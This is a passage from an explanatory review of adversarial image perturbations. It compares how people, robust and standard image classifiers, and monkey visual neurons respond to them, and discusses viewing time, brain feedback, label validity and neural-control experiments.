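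The targeted effect began at budgets well below 30. With the network trained at 3, people chose the target more than 10% of the time once the budget reached about 9, which is 6 levels per value if spread evenly. Random guessing would give a similar rate, but people made errors on only 11.6% of unperturbed pictures, so they wrongly chose any particular class about 1.5% of the time.

The starting picture mattered less than one might expect:

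| Starting picture | Answers naming the target, budget of 30 |
|---|---|
| Photographs from the main collection | 60% |
| Photographs of the same nine classes from elsewhere | 51% |
| Arbitrary photographs from the internet and social media | 55% |
| Random coloured noise | 70% |

Noise probably gave the highest rate because it contains no animal to compete with the target, much as the aeroplanes in the 32-level experiment supported neither "cat" nor "dog". For some classes, though, the pictures made from noise were unconvincing.

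Perturbations from the standard network hardly changed people's answers and had no targeted effect. This is consistent with the small biases that Veerabadran and colleagues found at 2 levels, because their side-by-side comparison can reveal effects that don't show up in naming, and they designed each perturbation on several networks at once.

To compare people with a network fairly, the team used a surrogate, a second network with the same architecture and adversarial training as the designer but a different random starting point. The attack used no gradients from either the surrogate or people. It typically needed about twice the budget to disrupt people at the same rate as the surrogate of the network trained at 3. The surrogate was still easier to disrupt because it was nearly a copy of the designer.

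These figures are lower bounds on human vulnerability. The team tested only one architecture, and a network that resembled human vision more closely might yield smaller perturbations with the same effect. The team also briefly checked infinity-norm attacks and, judging by eye, found the results comparable to those of L2 attacks, though slightly less clean. They report much weaker targeted effects from networks trained against infinity-norm attacks, but give no viewer error rates for this check, so the main result doesn't carry over directly to the 4-level and 8-level benchmarks.

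### Why robust training makes perturbations meaningful

At a budget of 30, designing the perturbations on a robust network instead of a standard one raised disruption in people from almost none to about 90%. No change of budget within the tested range had as large an effect for the standard network. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) offers a simple model that helps explain why.

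Suppose each picture belongs to class +1 or −1. It has one strong feature, which equals +1 or −1 and matches the class 95% of the time, and 10,000 faint features, which vary independently around a mean of 0.03 times the class with a standard deviation of 1. The sign of one faint feature predicts the class barely better than chance. But the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its expected value is three standard deviations from zero and its sign matches the class 99.9% of the time.

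Standard training produces a classifier that relies on the faint features because they give higher accuracy. If an attacker can change every feature by up to 0.06, shifting all the faint features toward the wrong class moves their average from 0.03 to −0.03, and this classifier is then right only 0.1% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong feature stays at 95%, because fooling it requires pushing that feature from +1 past zero, a change about 17 times the attacker's limit.

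Adversarial training therefore drives the classifier toward the strong feature. Tsipras and colleagues prove that in this model, any classifier that is right 99% of the time on ordinary pictures can be right at most 19% of the time under this attack.

If people also rely mostly on strong features, such as the outline of an ear, the model explains why attacks on robust networks fool them more than attacks on standard networks do. An attack on a standard network can change only faint patterns that people ignore, while an attack on a robust network gains little from those patterns and has to change the strong features.

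The gradients of real networks fit this account. Tsipras and colleagues plotted how strongly each pixel affected the error. The plots for robust networks followed edges and other recognisable parts of the picture, while those for standard networks looked like noise. When the researchers attacked robust networks with much larger perturbations than those used in training, the resulting images often looked like members of another class. The same attack on a standard network produced noisy versions of the original.

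Researchers call this property "perceptually aligned gradients". Adversarial training produces it, and Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found that randomized smoothing does too. That method classifies many noisy copies of a picture and takes the most common answer. The property therefore seems to come with robustness itself, though they say the link is still unexplained. The toy model is only a partial explanation, because it doesn't show that the features that survive robust training must be the ones people use.

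Better evidence comes from perturbations meant to help people recognise a picture. In *L-WISE*, Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues (2024) used a robust network to perturb animal photographs toward their correct class. Each of 62 people saw 288 pictures for 17 milliseconds each and chose from 16 answers. Accuracy rose from 75% on the original pictures to 84% with perturbations of L2 norm 20. Three ordinary enhancement tools, including Adobe Lightroom's automatic setting, had no significant effect, although their changes were larger on average, with L2 norms from 26 to 106. Damaging a picture can't make it easier to recognise, so the network's perturbations must have strengthened something that people use to recognise animals.

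Talbot and colleagues also used such perturbations to teach people to identify four unfamiliar species of moth. One group practised on photographs with perturbations that gradually shrank, and another practised on ordinary photographs. The perturbations visibly enlarged the spots on one species' wings, for example. In a final test on unperturbed photographs, the first group scored 58% and the second 47%, with 25% expected by chance. The first group could evidently apply what it had learned from the exaggerated photographs to ordinary ones.

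Networks other than the one used to design an image show a similar pattern. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) describes pictures that vary widely but produce about the same response in one network. People classified these pictures more accurately when that network was robust than when it was standard. The accuracy of other robust networks rose and fell with people's accuracy, but this was true of only some standard networks.

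Training a network to be more robust doesn't always make its perturbations better at fooling people. In the experiment by Gaziv and colleagues, the network trained with a budget of 1 was much less effective than the one trained with a budget of 3, and the one trained with a budget of 10 was somewhat less effective for a given attack budget. Perhaps a network trained at 1 still relies on patterns that people ignore, while one trained at 10 has also learned to ignore some that people use. That would explain why an intermediate training budget works best, but three budgets are too few to locate the best value.

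### Unhurried viewers at 8 levels

Perturbations within an ordinary benchmark budget can also change what people see. Bartoldson and colleagues attacked their best CIFAR-10 network with AutoAttack at 8 levels, and the network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test pictures. Three people then labelled all 2,629 attacked pictures and rated their confidence as low or high. They worked in batches of 100, at home or in their offices, with no time limit. Afterwards they labelled the unaltered versions.

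The team added GPT-4, a model that handles both text and images, as a fourth rater of the attacked pictures. They called a picture valid if two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 pictures were valid and 727 were invalid.

On 39% of the invalid pictures, about 284, most people gave the same wrong answer as the network. The team calls these pictures deceptive. One picture of a horse, for example, came to look like a dog. The other invalid pictures are ambiguous, meaning that people could make out no clear object. Deceptive pictures make up about 3% of the test set but account for 11% of the network's errors under attack, and the benchmark counts these answers as errors even though most people gave the same ones.

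The estimate that people would score 90.46% on the full attacked test set combines the three raters' average accuracy of about 64% on the 2,629 pictures with an assumed 100% on the other 7,371. Real raters would surely have missed a few of those. The attack also targeted a network, so we can infer little from the estimate about how people would do against an attack designed for them.

The study's small scale is a more serious limit. All three raters belonged to the research group, so they knew what the study was about and may have looked at the pictures differently from ordinary viewers. CIFAR-10 pictures are also tiny, and many are hard to recognise even unaltered. The raters did 25% worse on the attacked pictures than on the unaltered ones, so the attack clearly had an effect, but the count of 727 includes any pictures they would have misread anyway. The result is good evidence that a change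 of 8 levels can alter what unhurried people see in a tiny picture, and a rough guide to how often this happens.

### Was the person fooled, or did the picture change class?

Elsayed and colleagues could assume that their perturbations didn't change the true class, because viewers who weren't rushed generally still named the original class. That reasoning doesn't apply to perturbations designed on robust networks, because the raters of the CIFAR-10 pictures had unlimited time and the effect that Gaziv and colleagues found didn't fade with longer viewing.

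Bartoldson and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from the same kind of disagreement. They argue that if careful viewers no longer see a horse, then "horse" is no longer the right label and the attack has produced an invalid picture, so nobody was fooled.

We can't tell which of these views is right from the size of the perturbation. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, give an example with a photograph of a tennis ball and a strawberry. A change with an L2 norm of 24.3 is nearly invisible. A smaller change, with a norm of 23.2, removes the tennis ball, so anyone who then answers "strawberry" is right.

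They use this to define a second kind of adversarial example, in which the correct label changes but the network's answer doesn't. An extreme case is a network that gives the same answer to every picture. It is useless even though it is perfectly robust, since no perturbation can change its answer.

For a more realistic test, they altered handwritten digits. To alter an 8, for example, they searched the training set for the most similar digit of another class, allowing small rotations and shifts, and then made the 8 look more like that digit. Forty people judged the results.

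- When the attack could change only a few pixels (26 on average) but by any amount, people gave 55 of 100 digits a new label.
- When it could change every pixel by up to 30% of the brightness range, or about 77 levels, people gave 21 of 100 a new label.

On the 21 digits altered by the second method, nearly every network tested kept the old label, including those trained to resist such changes. A standard network did no better, so this result doesn't show that robust training caused the errors. The first method gives some evidence that robust training can cause them. On the digits it successfully altered, the standard network agreed with people's new labels 54% of the time, while a network built to resist changes to a few pixels agreed only 38% of the time. A benchmark that keeps the original labels would have counted many of that network's wrong answers as correct.

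The right label for a photograph can be what the camera pointed at or what the picture looks like to people who examine it carefully. These labels differ if a photograph of a dog is perturbed until it looks like a cat even on careful examination. Someone who uses the photograph as evidence of what happened needs the first label, and has been fooled if they believe the camera pointed at a cat. The second label matters for testing whether a network sees as people do, and a tester using it has no reason to call a viewer who answers "cat" mistaken. The measured disruption rate is the same whichever label is considered right.

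The choice does affect how large the gap between people and networks appears:

| Pictures counted | Best network of Bartoldson and colleagues | Average person (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 attacked pictures | 73.71% | 90.46% |
| Without the 727 invalid pictures | 79.49% | 96.46% |

The network makes 2.8 times as many errors as people when all the pictures are included, and 5.8 times as many when the invalid ones are excluded. The team excluded those pictures because people had failed on them, so the second ratio favours people. It seems fairer to keep every picture and compare how often people and the network change their answers, whatever those changes are called.

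### Where people and robust networks disagree

People and robust networks can respond to the same perturbations and still classify pictures differently. Reznik and colleagues looked for such disagreements using the artificial images described earlier, which pairs of robust networks classify differently. They made each image with an image generator, a program that turns a list of numbers into a photograph-like picture, and adjusted the numbers until one network confidently answered, say, "lion" and the other "race car". Ten people then chose between the two answers for each picture, with no time limit.

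Each of the four networks used to make the pictures matched people's choices only about half the time on the pictures that targeted it. The majority answer of the other nine viewers predicted a person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time, so people weren't just guessing. Even when all ten viewers agreed on a picture, the networks matched them only 45.3% to 54.5% of the time.

The design forces the four networks' average score to be 50%, but individual networks can score higher or lower. In a simulation, Reznik and colleagues generated the "human" answers from one network's outputs, and that network scored 85.5% to 87.9%. A network that sorted these pictures as people do would therefore have scored well above 50%. On pictures that targeted the other three networks, each network agreed with people 64.6% to 72.0% of the time, so much of the failure was specific to the targeted network.

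Reznik and colleagues reconcile this with the 60% success rate of targeted perturbations by explaining that adversarial training only teaches a network to keep its answer within a small distance of real photographs, 4 levels for their four networks. Their pictures came from a generator and had no original photograph nearby, so they lay outside every region the training had covered. The networks had not learned from it where one class should end and another begin in those areas.

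That can't be the full explanation, because a perturbation of 30 is also far outside the region covered by a training budget of 3. How the pictures were chosen probably matters as much. Gaziv and colleagues started from a photograph and followed one robust network's gradients, which tend to add features that people recognise. They didn't search for cases where people and the network would disagree. Reznik and colleagues kept only pictures on which two networks gave opposite answers, so at least one network had to disagree with whatever a viewer chose. Selecting pictures this way can make networks and people seem less alike than they are overall.

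The targeted attack also never worked every time. At a budget of 30, about 40% of answers named something other than the target, so robust networks could still often be wrong about what people see.

Among 17 additional robust networks in the newer study, Reznik and colleagues found no significant relation between accuracy under attack and agreement with people, but with so few networks they could have detected only a strong relation. A network near the top of the RobustBench table therefore isn't necessarily better for designing perturbations that fool people than one further down.

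## Does brief presentation explain why people were fooled?

People in the 32-level experiment saw each picture only briefly, so they might not have made the same mistakes in ordinary viewing. One NIPS reviewer objected that people generally see the world without a time limit, and another asked how the participants would do with more or less time.

Elsayed and colleagues kept the display short to make errors common enough to measure. They also wanted to limit feedback in the brain so that it would work more like their feedforward networks, which pass signals only forward. If only the first reason holds, a perturbation may influence unhurried viewers just as strongly but cause fewer errors. If the second reason also holds, the perturbation may influence them less.

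A larger rise in errors under time pressure is not enough to show that feedback protects people, because a brief glimpse can produce the same pattern just by making impressions more variable. Suppose a viewer's impression of a cat picture varies randomly around an average on the "cat" side of the boundary between "cat" and "dog". After a glimpse, the average is 1 standard deviation from the boundary, and the viewer says "dog" 15.9% of the time. Longer viewing cuts the random variation to a third, which puts the average 3 standard deviations from the boundary and lowers the error rate to 0.1%. A perturbation then moves the average a fifth of the way to the boundary. The error rate rises to 21.2% after a glimpse but only to 0.8% with longer viewing. The perturbation moved the impression equally far in both cases, yet it added nearly eight times as many errors after the glimpse.

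### What a mask does to the brain's processing

The neural reason depends on timing, which *Probing feedforward and feedback contributions to awareness with visual masking* (Tapia and Beck, 2014) reviews. A signal from the eye reaches the primary visual cortex, the first cortical stage of visual processing, 55 to 70 milliseconds after a picture appears. It then moves forward through later areas in what is called the feedforward sweep. Later areas also send signals back to earlier ones, and neurons within an area influence each other. By common estimates, this feedback, also called recurrent processing, affects activity from about 100 milliseconds after the picture appears.

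A backward mask seems to interfere mainly with the feedback. In recordings from the primary visual cortex of primates, masks suppressed activity after 100 milliseconds but generally left the earlier response alone. Electrical recordings from people's scalps also showed that when a mask hid the target, the first stage of brain activity, lasting about 110 milliseconds, remained, while two later stages disappeared.

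The first forward sweep is enough for some quick decisions. In *The power of the feed-forward sweep*, VanRullen (2008) describes an experiment in which people had to press a button as fast as possible when they saw the letter P. On some trials, a P appeared for 26 milliseconds before another letter replaced it, and people consciously saw only the second letter. Their earliest correct presses were still responses to the P, and the second letter began to affect their presses only about 25 milliseconds later. VanRullen concludes that the forward sweep can trigger a response by itself, but that conscious perception probably takes about another 100 milliseconds of feedback.

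These timings suggest that the 2018 display reduced feedback without eliminating it. The mask began 63 milliseconds after the picture, and its signal took roughly another 60 milliseconds to reach the primary visual cortex. Feedback could therefore have been under way for about 20 milliseconds while the picture's own signal was still arriving. Feedback between neighbouring areas can start much sooner, with delays as short as 10 milliseconds, according to *Early recurrent feedback facilitates visual object recognition under challenging conditions*. The subjects also had more than two seconds to answer after the last mask. Elsayed and colleagues used random patterns as masks, and Tapia and Beck warn that noise patterns may mask photographs poorly, since other scenes hide scenes best.

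A short display may even make the brain rely more on feedback. *Ultra-Rapid serial visual presentation reveals dynamics of feedforward and feedback processes* reports that when pictures appeared more briefly, information about their category emerged later in the brain. The researchers interpreted this delay as recurrent processing compensating for a weaker initial signal.

Scientists also disagree about how short a display must be to keep visual processing feedforward. *The Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition* treats the processing of even a masked 200-millisecond display as mostly feedforward, while *Recurrent Processing during Object Recognition* argues that no visual processing is purely feedforward.

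### Do hurried people make the same mistakes as networks?

If a masked glimpse made people see more like a feedforward network, they should start to misclassify the same pictures as networks do. Klein, Brendel and Wichmann (2026), in *Behavioral differences between humans and machines arise early in visual processing*, tested this with six display times from 8.3 to 267 milliseconds, each followed by a mask. People sorted pictures into eight classes and had 800 milliseconds to answer. The researchers then compared their mistakes with those of ten networks, using a measure called error consistency:

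κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two observers agree on a picture if both classify it correctly or both get it wrong. If each is right on 80% of pictures and their mistakes are unrelated, they agree on 68% of pictures by chance (0.8² + 0.2²). If they actually agree on 81%, κ is about 0.4.

Agreement between people and networks rose as the display got longer, and it never exceeded the level of about 0.4 found in earlier work with longer displays. Klein and colleagues estimate that their procedure left at most 200 milliseconds for feedback. The median answer took 694 milliseconds, including about 367 to press the button. A signal needs about 100 milliseconds to reach the inferior temporal cortex, a late visual area involved in recognising objects.

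This is evidence against feedback being the main reason people and networks make different mistakes. However, people guess more often at short display times, which pushes κ toward zero and could hide a real increase in similarity. The pictures were also noisy or blurred instead of adversarially perturbed, so a short display could still make people more vulnerable to attack.

### Does extra time protect people from the 2018 perturbations?

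Elsayed and colleagues reasoned that their perturbations fooled only hurried people, and that feedback and sideways connections in the brain probably protected unhurried people. If so, building similar connections into networks might make them more robust. But they also suggested that unhurried people might still be highly vulnerable to other perturbations, which don't transfer from feedforward networks.

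Both explanations assume that the perturbations didn't fool unhurried people, and in 2018 the evidence for this was thin. The experiment had no untimed version of the main task. In an email survey after the experiment, thirteen unhurried people all recognised the spider that others had called a snake. For the other images, the researchers invited readers to look at the printed pictures.

In the study's one comparison involving time, the bias toward the targeted class was significant only among fast answers. This fits the idea that feedback had time to correct the slow ones. But fast and slow responders saw the pictures for equally long, and people were not randomly assigned to answer quickly or slowly. The researchers suggested that a persuasive perturbation may have made people answer faster. Also, a significant result in one group and a nonsignificant result in another do not prove that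 the groups differ.

The untimed control by Veerabadran and colleagues is a better test. Upright 32-level perturbations still caused more errors than flipped ones (13.5% against 8.9%). Chance alone would produce a difference this large in fewer than one in a thousand such studies. The 4.6-point difference is also within the 4 to 9 points found with the brief display.

The same rise in error rate can reflect different amounts of influence, as the toy calculation showed. In that model, the rise from 8.9% to 13.5% with unlimited time means that the perturbation moved the average impression about 18% of the way to the boundary. The figure for brief viewing depends on the error rate with flipped perturbations. If that rate was between 15% and 25%, a rise of 4 to 9 points means a move of 15% to 39%. Unlimited time could therefore have roughly halved the perturbations' influence or left it unchanged.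 This range is only a rough guide, because the two experiments tested different people and the untimed one used only images of cats and dogs.

The control therefore contradicts the claim that extra time removes the effect altogether. In the paired comparisons, feedback evidently did not remove all the misleading evidence either. Viewers also had unlimited time, yet they leaned slightly toward the suggested class when the perturbation was 2 levels, which is too small to hide much of a photograph. This makes it less convincing to defend the neural account by arguing that perturbations both hide details, which extra time can't restore, and add misleading evidence, which feedback removes.

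Those comparisons also meet the statistical need without a time limit, so researchers no longer need to hurry people just to detect small effects.

### Longer viewing and perturbations from robust networks

In *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*, Gaziv and colleagues varied the display time for images with perturbations designed on robust networks. They showed the images for 17 to 800 milliseconds, using a subset of their untargeted perturbations with an L2 norm of 20, which is about 13 levels per colour value if spread evenly. They found that the disruption rate was largely stable. Displays longer than the original 200 milliseconds did not change it, and shorter ones increased it modestly at most.

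If feedback protected people from these perturbations, the disruption rate should have fallen as viewing time increased. In 800 milliseconds, the brain has time for plenty of feedback and the viewer can look at several parts of the picture. That is still far from unlimited viewing, but the raters of the attacked CIFAR-10 pictures had no time limit and still often agreed with the network's wrong answer.

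The results for short displays are harder to interpret because the team did not use a mask, a second image that interrupts processing of the first. Even after a 17-millisecond flash, the brain could keep processing the picture, and people had unlimited time to answer. The experiment therefore varied display time much more than processing time. An unmasked picture shown for 17 milliseconds may get more feedback processing in the brain than a masked one shown for 63 milliseconds.

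Display time strongly affects accuracy when there is a mask. In Klein and colleagues' experiment, people classified only about 40% of pictures correctly at 17 milliseconds. At 267 milliseconds, they classified 87% to 95% correctly, depending on whether the picture was blurred, noisy or unaltered. If Gaziv and colleagues had used masks, people would probably have made many more errors at the shortest times, on both perturbed and unperturbed pictures. The researchers would then have had to separate the perturbation's effect from the general difficulty of seeing the picture.

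The results for longer displays support half of the alternative explanation that Elsayed and colleagues proposed, since people with more time are still vulnerable to other perturbations. But the networks used to find these perturbations were ResNet-50s, which also lack feedback. Unlike standard ResNet-50s, they were adversarially trained, so the 2018 attack apparently missed stronger perturbations more because of how its networks were trained than because they lacked feedback.

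### Are networks with feedback more robust?

Adversarial training makes feedforward networks much more robust, so feedback can't be the only source of robustness. People's resistance to perturbations designed on standard networks therefore doesn't by itself show that they rely on feedback.

Feedback does seem to help some networks, though. *Neural Networks with Recurrent Generative Feedback* (2020) describes a network that passes information forward and then back to its earlier layers several times. The feedback made it more robust to attack than the same kind of network without it. Adding feedback to adversarial training brought a further improvement on CIFAR-10 and on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing.

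Veerabadran and colleagues cite this work and a study of sideways connections to support their view that feedback helps make people more robust than networks.

Some of the benefit of feedback may come from its effect on learning rather than its use while a person looks at a picture. In *Recurrent Feedback Improves Feedforward Representations in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), training with feedback produced a feedforward network that was more robust to noise, partly hidden objects and adversarial attacks. If feedback shapes the brain in a similar way, even the first feedforward sweep would benefit, and a mask would not remove that protection.

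Feedback also adds computation, which might help by itself. *Recurrent issues with deep neural network models of visual recognition* (Maniquet, Op de Beeck and Costantino, 2025) compared fifteen networks, with and without feedback, on pictures with clutter, hidden parts or scrambled detail. It also tested 218 people, who saw each picture for 50 milliseconds, with or without a mask. Larger networks did better whether or not they had feedback, and feedback didn't make networks match people's behaviour more closely. The pictures were not adversarial, so the study doesn't settle whether feedback helps against attacks.

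Feedback also does not prevent a white-box attack. A network that repeats its feedback cycle a fixed number of times performs the same calculation as a deeper feedforward network that reuses the same weights, so an attacker can compute the gradient through every repetition, although this takes more work.

Evidence from monkeys is a better reason to think that feedback matters for difficult pictures. Kar, Kubilius and colleagues (2019), in *Evidence that recurrent circuits are critical to the ventral stream's execution*, compared feedforward networks with recordings from the inferior temporal cortex. The networks predicted about 50% of the variation in the earliest responses to different pictures, but less than 20% between 150 and 200 milliseconds after a picture appeared. For many of the hardest pictures, the neurons' activity began to identify the object during this later period. A perturbation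 designed on a feedforward network could therefore lose some of its influence as the response continues.

### Which claims about time hold up

Apparently nobody has varied viewing time and perturbation budget together while using a mask, so the neural account is untested for the 2018 perturbations. A direct test would show people the same perturbed and flipped versions at several budgets and start the mask at different times. If extra time only makes impressions less variable, a given perturbation should move the average impression the same fraction of the way to the boundary at every display time. If feedback protects people, that fraction should shrink as the mask comes later, and the attacker should need a larger budget to restore it.

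The evidence so far supports different conclusions for different perturbations. The short display made the effect of the 32-level perturbations easier to measure and may have strengthened it. But people still made errors without a time limit, so the short display was not the only cause. Ordinary networks can produce 2-level perturbations that slightly bias people even with unlimited time. Perturbations designed on robust networks have a large effect that shows no sign of fading by 800 milliseconds, so time pressure can't explain why they work.

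## How much of the gap comes from having no direct access to the brain?

An attacker can use a network's gradients to find a perturbation close to the worst one the size limit allows, whereas experiments on people have had to rely on transfer attacks. Even the comparison of 52% for people with 85.3% for a network, which used transfer attacks on both, does not show how people would fare against an attack designed for them.

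Experiments on people give a lower bound on human sensitivity. If one perturbation within a size limit shifts people's answers by some amount, the worst perturbation within that limit shifts them at least as much. A fully informed attacker would need a perturbation no larger than the smallest one that has produced the same effect in an experiment, and possibly a smaller one.

A simple case shows how much a borrowed perturbation can waste. Suppose a response is a weighted sum of the numbers in a picture, with weights w. Under an L2 limit, the best perturbation points in the same direction as w and shifts the response by ε · ‖w‖. A perturbation of the same size in another direction shifts it by

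ε · ‖w‖ · c

where c is the cosine similarity of the two directions, which is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. The attacker then needs 1/c times the budget for the same effect. If c is 0.1, a target that is exactly as sensitive as a network will look ten times as robust.

The same mistake can happen with real networks. Researchers who could build attacks only from a standard network would have thought the robust CIFAR-10 network from Mądry's group was almost immune, but attacks that use the robust network's own gradients often fool it.

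### An attack on neurons in a monkey

Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, came much closer to a white-box attack on a brain. They implanted electrodes in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex and recorded from 21 sites, each of which picks up the activity of several neurons. Then they built a network model of those sites and improved it every day:

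1. They started with a ResNet-50 that had adversarial training, and added weights that turned its internal responses into a predicted firing rate for each site. These weights were random at first.
2. For each site and picture, they used projected gradient descent to look for the perturbation that would raise or lower the predicted rate the most.
3. They showed the monkey the original and perturbed pictures in random order, for 100 milliseconds each, and counted the spikes (the neurons' electrical pulses) between 70 and 170 milliseconds after each picture appeared.
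4. They retrained the model on the recorded responses and used it the next day to attack new pictures.

The experiment ran for six days. At an L2 norm of 1, the perturbations' effect on the neurons grew 2.7-fold between the second day and the sixth, while the number of recorded responses available for training the model rose from 20,000 to 100,000. The effect probably grew because the attack improved, not because the neurons changed. If the effect is proportional to the perturbation's norm, an attacker with the second day's model would have needed a norm 2.7 times as large to match the sixth day's result. A seventh day might have increased the effect further.

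An L2 norm of 1 is tiny. Spread evenly over a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, it changes each colour value by about two-thirds of a level. Turning a single pixel from black to white gives a norm of 1.73. Guo and colleagues also showed 50 people pairs of pictures in quick succession and asked whether the two were identical. With perturbations of this size, people were right 51% of the time, and chance is 50%.

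To compare neurons with the units of a network, the researchers defined a normalised sensitivity:

normalised sensitivity at ε = (average of the largest response change within ε) / σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of a site's responses to many unaltered pictures. If σ is 40 spikes per second and perturbations change the site's firing rate by 60 on average, its normalised sensitivity is 1.5. Dividing by σ makes firing rates comparable with a network's activations, which are in arbitrary units.

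Neurons' responses to the same picture also vary, so two recordings will differ even if a perturbation does nothing. The researchers therefore counted a change as positive if it went in the direction the previous day's model had predicted, and as negative otherwise. Random variation then averages out to zero, but any wrong prediction makes the neurons look less sensitive than they are.

The responses of units in a standard ResNet-50 changed by more than ten times their normal variation, and the monkey's neural sites were about ten times less sensitive. But the sites were slightly more sensitive than the units of two robust networks trained with an L2 budget of 3. The researchers kept the strongest of 100 white-box attacks on each network unit, so the network figures should be close to the true maximum, while the monkey's figure could be well below it. The true gap between these neurons and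 the standard network is therefore probably tenfold or less, and a better attack on the neurons would show them to be even more sensitive than the robust networks.

Small perturbations could also override what a site normally prefers. Guo and colleagues found the ImageNet classes that each site responded to most and least, then perturbed pictures from the least preferred class. On average, an L2 norm of about 4 (2.6 levels if spread evenly) was enough to make a site fire as strongly as it did for its preferred class. At a norm of 10, or 6.6 levels, the sites averaged 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for their preferred classes. One site that normally responded weakly to dogs fired strongly at a perturbed picture of a dog. The perturbed pictures usually didn't look like the preferred class, however.

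These results come from a small number of sites, and a site's sensitivity isn't an error rate. A network or a brain can have sensitive parts and still give stable answers if later stages cancel the changes or don't respond to them.

### Steering several neurons at once

Later work extended the method to groups of neurons. Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, ran six experiments on three monkeys, typically with about ten sites each. They aimed to raise activity at chosen sites without changing it at the others. They recorded responses to ordinary photographs on one day, fitted a robust network overnight, and showed perturbed pictures the next day.

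At one neural site, ordinary pictures produced between 54 and 294 spikes per second, and perturbed ones averaged 514. The other sites hardly changed. When the researchers tried to shift the activity of arbitrary combinations of sites, the intended shift was typically 2.7 standard deviations, about 2.6 times the unintended one. They describe the changes to the pictures as nearly imperceptible, but they limited the predicted side effects rather than the pixel norm, so these figures don't give a perturbation budget.

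The model consistently predicted larger effects than the perturbations produced in the monkeys' neurons. To find out why, Gaziv and colleagues replaced the monkey with a simulated one made of units from the same network they were using as a model. Even with as many training pictures as ImageNet contains, the ratio of intended to unintended effects was five times worse than predicted. This attacker already had the right network and only had to learn how its units mapped onto the recorded sites, whereas an attacker of a real brain also has to get the network right.

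The choice of network matters even when two networks seem to model the brain equally well. Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, fitted a standard and a robust ResNet-50 to the same neurons in two monkeys. Both networks predicted responses to ordinary photographs about equally well. The researchers then used each network to alter ten photographs in 11 steps, from a version meant to suppress a neuron's firing to one meant to strongly increase it. The average correlation between the intended steps and actual firing was 0.855 for the robust network and 0.470 for the standard one in the first monkey, and 0.711 and 0.308 in the second.

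Wang (2025) summarises a larger version of the experiment in *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*. It used five monkeys and ten networks, and adversarially trained networks again gave the best control. The Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026), by Prince, Wang and colleagues, describes sweeps that aim for firing rates far beyond a neuron's normal range. The experiments tested control over firing rates and didn't look for the smallest effective perturbation. However, they offer a neural reason why perturbations from standard networks barely affect what people report, because those perturbations also change firing rates less reliably.

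*A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* (Wang, Prince and colleagues, 2026) explains how a model can predict neurons' responses well and still fail to control them. Ordinary photographs vary a lot in their coarse patterns and little in their finest ones, so they hardly constrain the weight a model gives to fine patterns.

Suppose a neuron responds only to a coarse pattern. Across photographs, the strength of this pattern has a standard deviation of 10, while the strength of a fine pattern has a standard deviation of 0.1. A model correctly gives the coarse pattern a weight of 1 but gives the fine one a weight of 5 when it should be 0. This mistake barely affects the model's predictions on ordinary photographs, which correlate with the neuron's responses at 0.999. But an attack designed on the model changes the fine pattern five times as much as the coarse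 one. The cosine similarity c is then 1/√26, or about 0.2, so the attacker needs about five times the budget of someone who knows the neuron's true weights.

For human brains, the evidence is still mostly indirect. In *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard*, McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025) fitted networks to recordings from four people, covering brain areas that respond to faces, bodies and places. The recordings came from functional MRI, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. Perturbations with an L2 norm of 5, too small for viewers in a pilot test to notice, drastically changed the predicted responses. Perturbations designed on one standard model often failed on others, while those from robust models carried over better. An earlier abstract by McNeal, Deb and Ratan Murty (2025), *Small-scale adversarial perturbations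 expose key differences between ANN-based vision encoding models*, reports similar fragility at 3 levels.

Both studies attacked models of the brain rather than actual brains. McNeal and Ratan Murty attribute the drastic changes in the models' responses to a fault in the models, reasoning that a change people can't see shouldn't alter a brain's response. That reasoning is doubtful, because the monkey recordings showed real neurons responding to changes that people could barely detect. A scanner experiment in the conference session *Functional Organization of Visual Pathways 2* activated chosen brain areas in 12 people, but it used entirely new synthetic images instead of small changes to photographs.

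### Why do reports stay stable if neurons don't?

In the nine-way naming test described earlier, people chose the attack's target more than 10% of the time only once the L2 budget reached about 9. At nearly the same budget, Guo and colleagues could make single sites in the brain respond more strongly than they did to their preferred pictures. They call this an apparent paradox and suggest that people's reports may be less stable than they seem, or that something in the brain may correct the errors.

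The first suggestion is hard to dismiss, because nobody has attacked human reports as thoroughly as Guo and colleagues attacked neurons. Their test of people asked only whether two pictures were identical, not what they showed. Perturbations from robust networks change most people's answers at a budget of 30 without being fitted to any viewer's brain. Fitted perturbations might do the same at a much lower budget.

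Even a perfect attack on one site may not change what a person sees. Suppose a decision depends on the average of 1,000 sites, and the average has to move by one standard deviation to change the answer. Pushing a single site by five standard deviations moves the average by only 0.005 standard deviations. To change the answer, an attacker would have to push many sites in the right combination, and because the perturbation's size is limited, it could push each one less. This explanation fits the 2025 experiments on groups of neurons, in which the perturbations moved the chosen sites but not most of the others. It also requires no special mechanism for correcting errors, and it probably explains much of the puzzle.

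These neurons can influence reports. *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior* (2025) describes how electrical stimulation of monkeys' high-level visual cortex, guided by a network model, steered the animals' visual choices. But an electric current affects many neighbouring neurons at once, unlike a perturbation designed for a single site.

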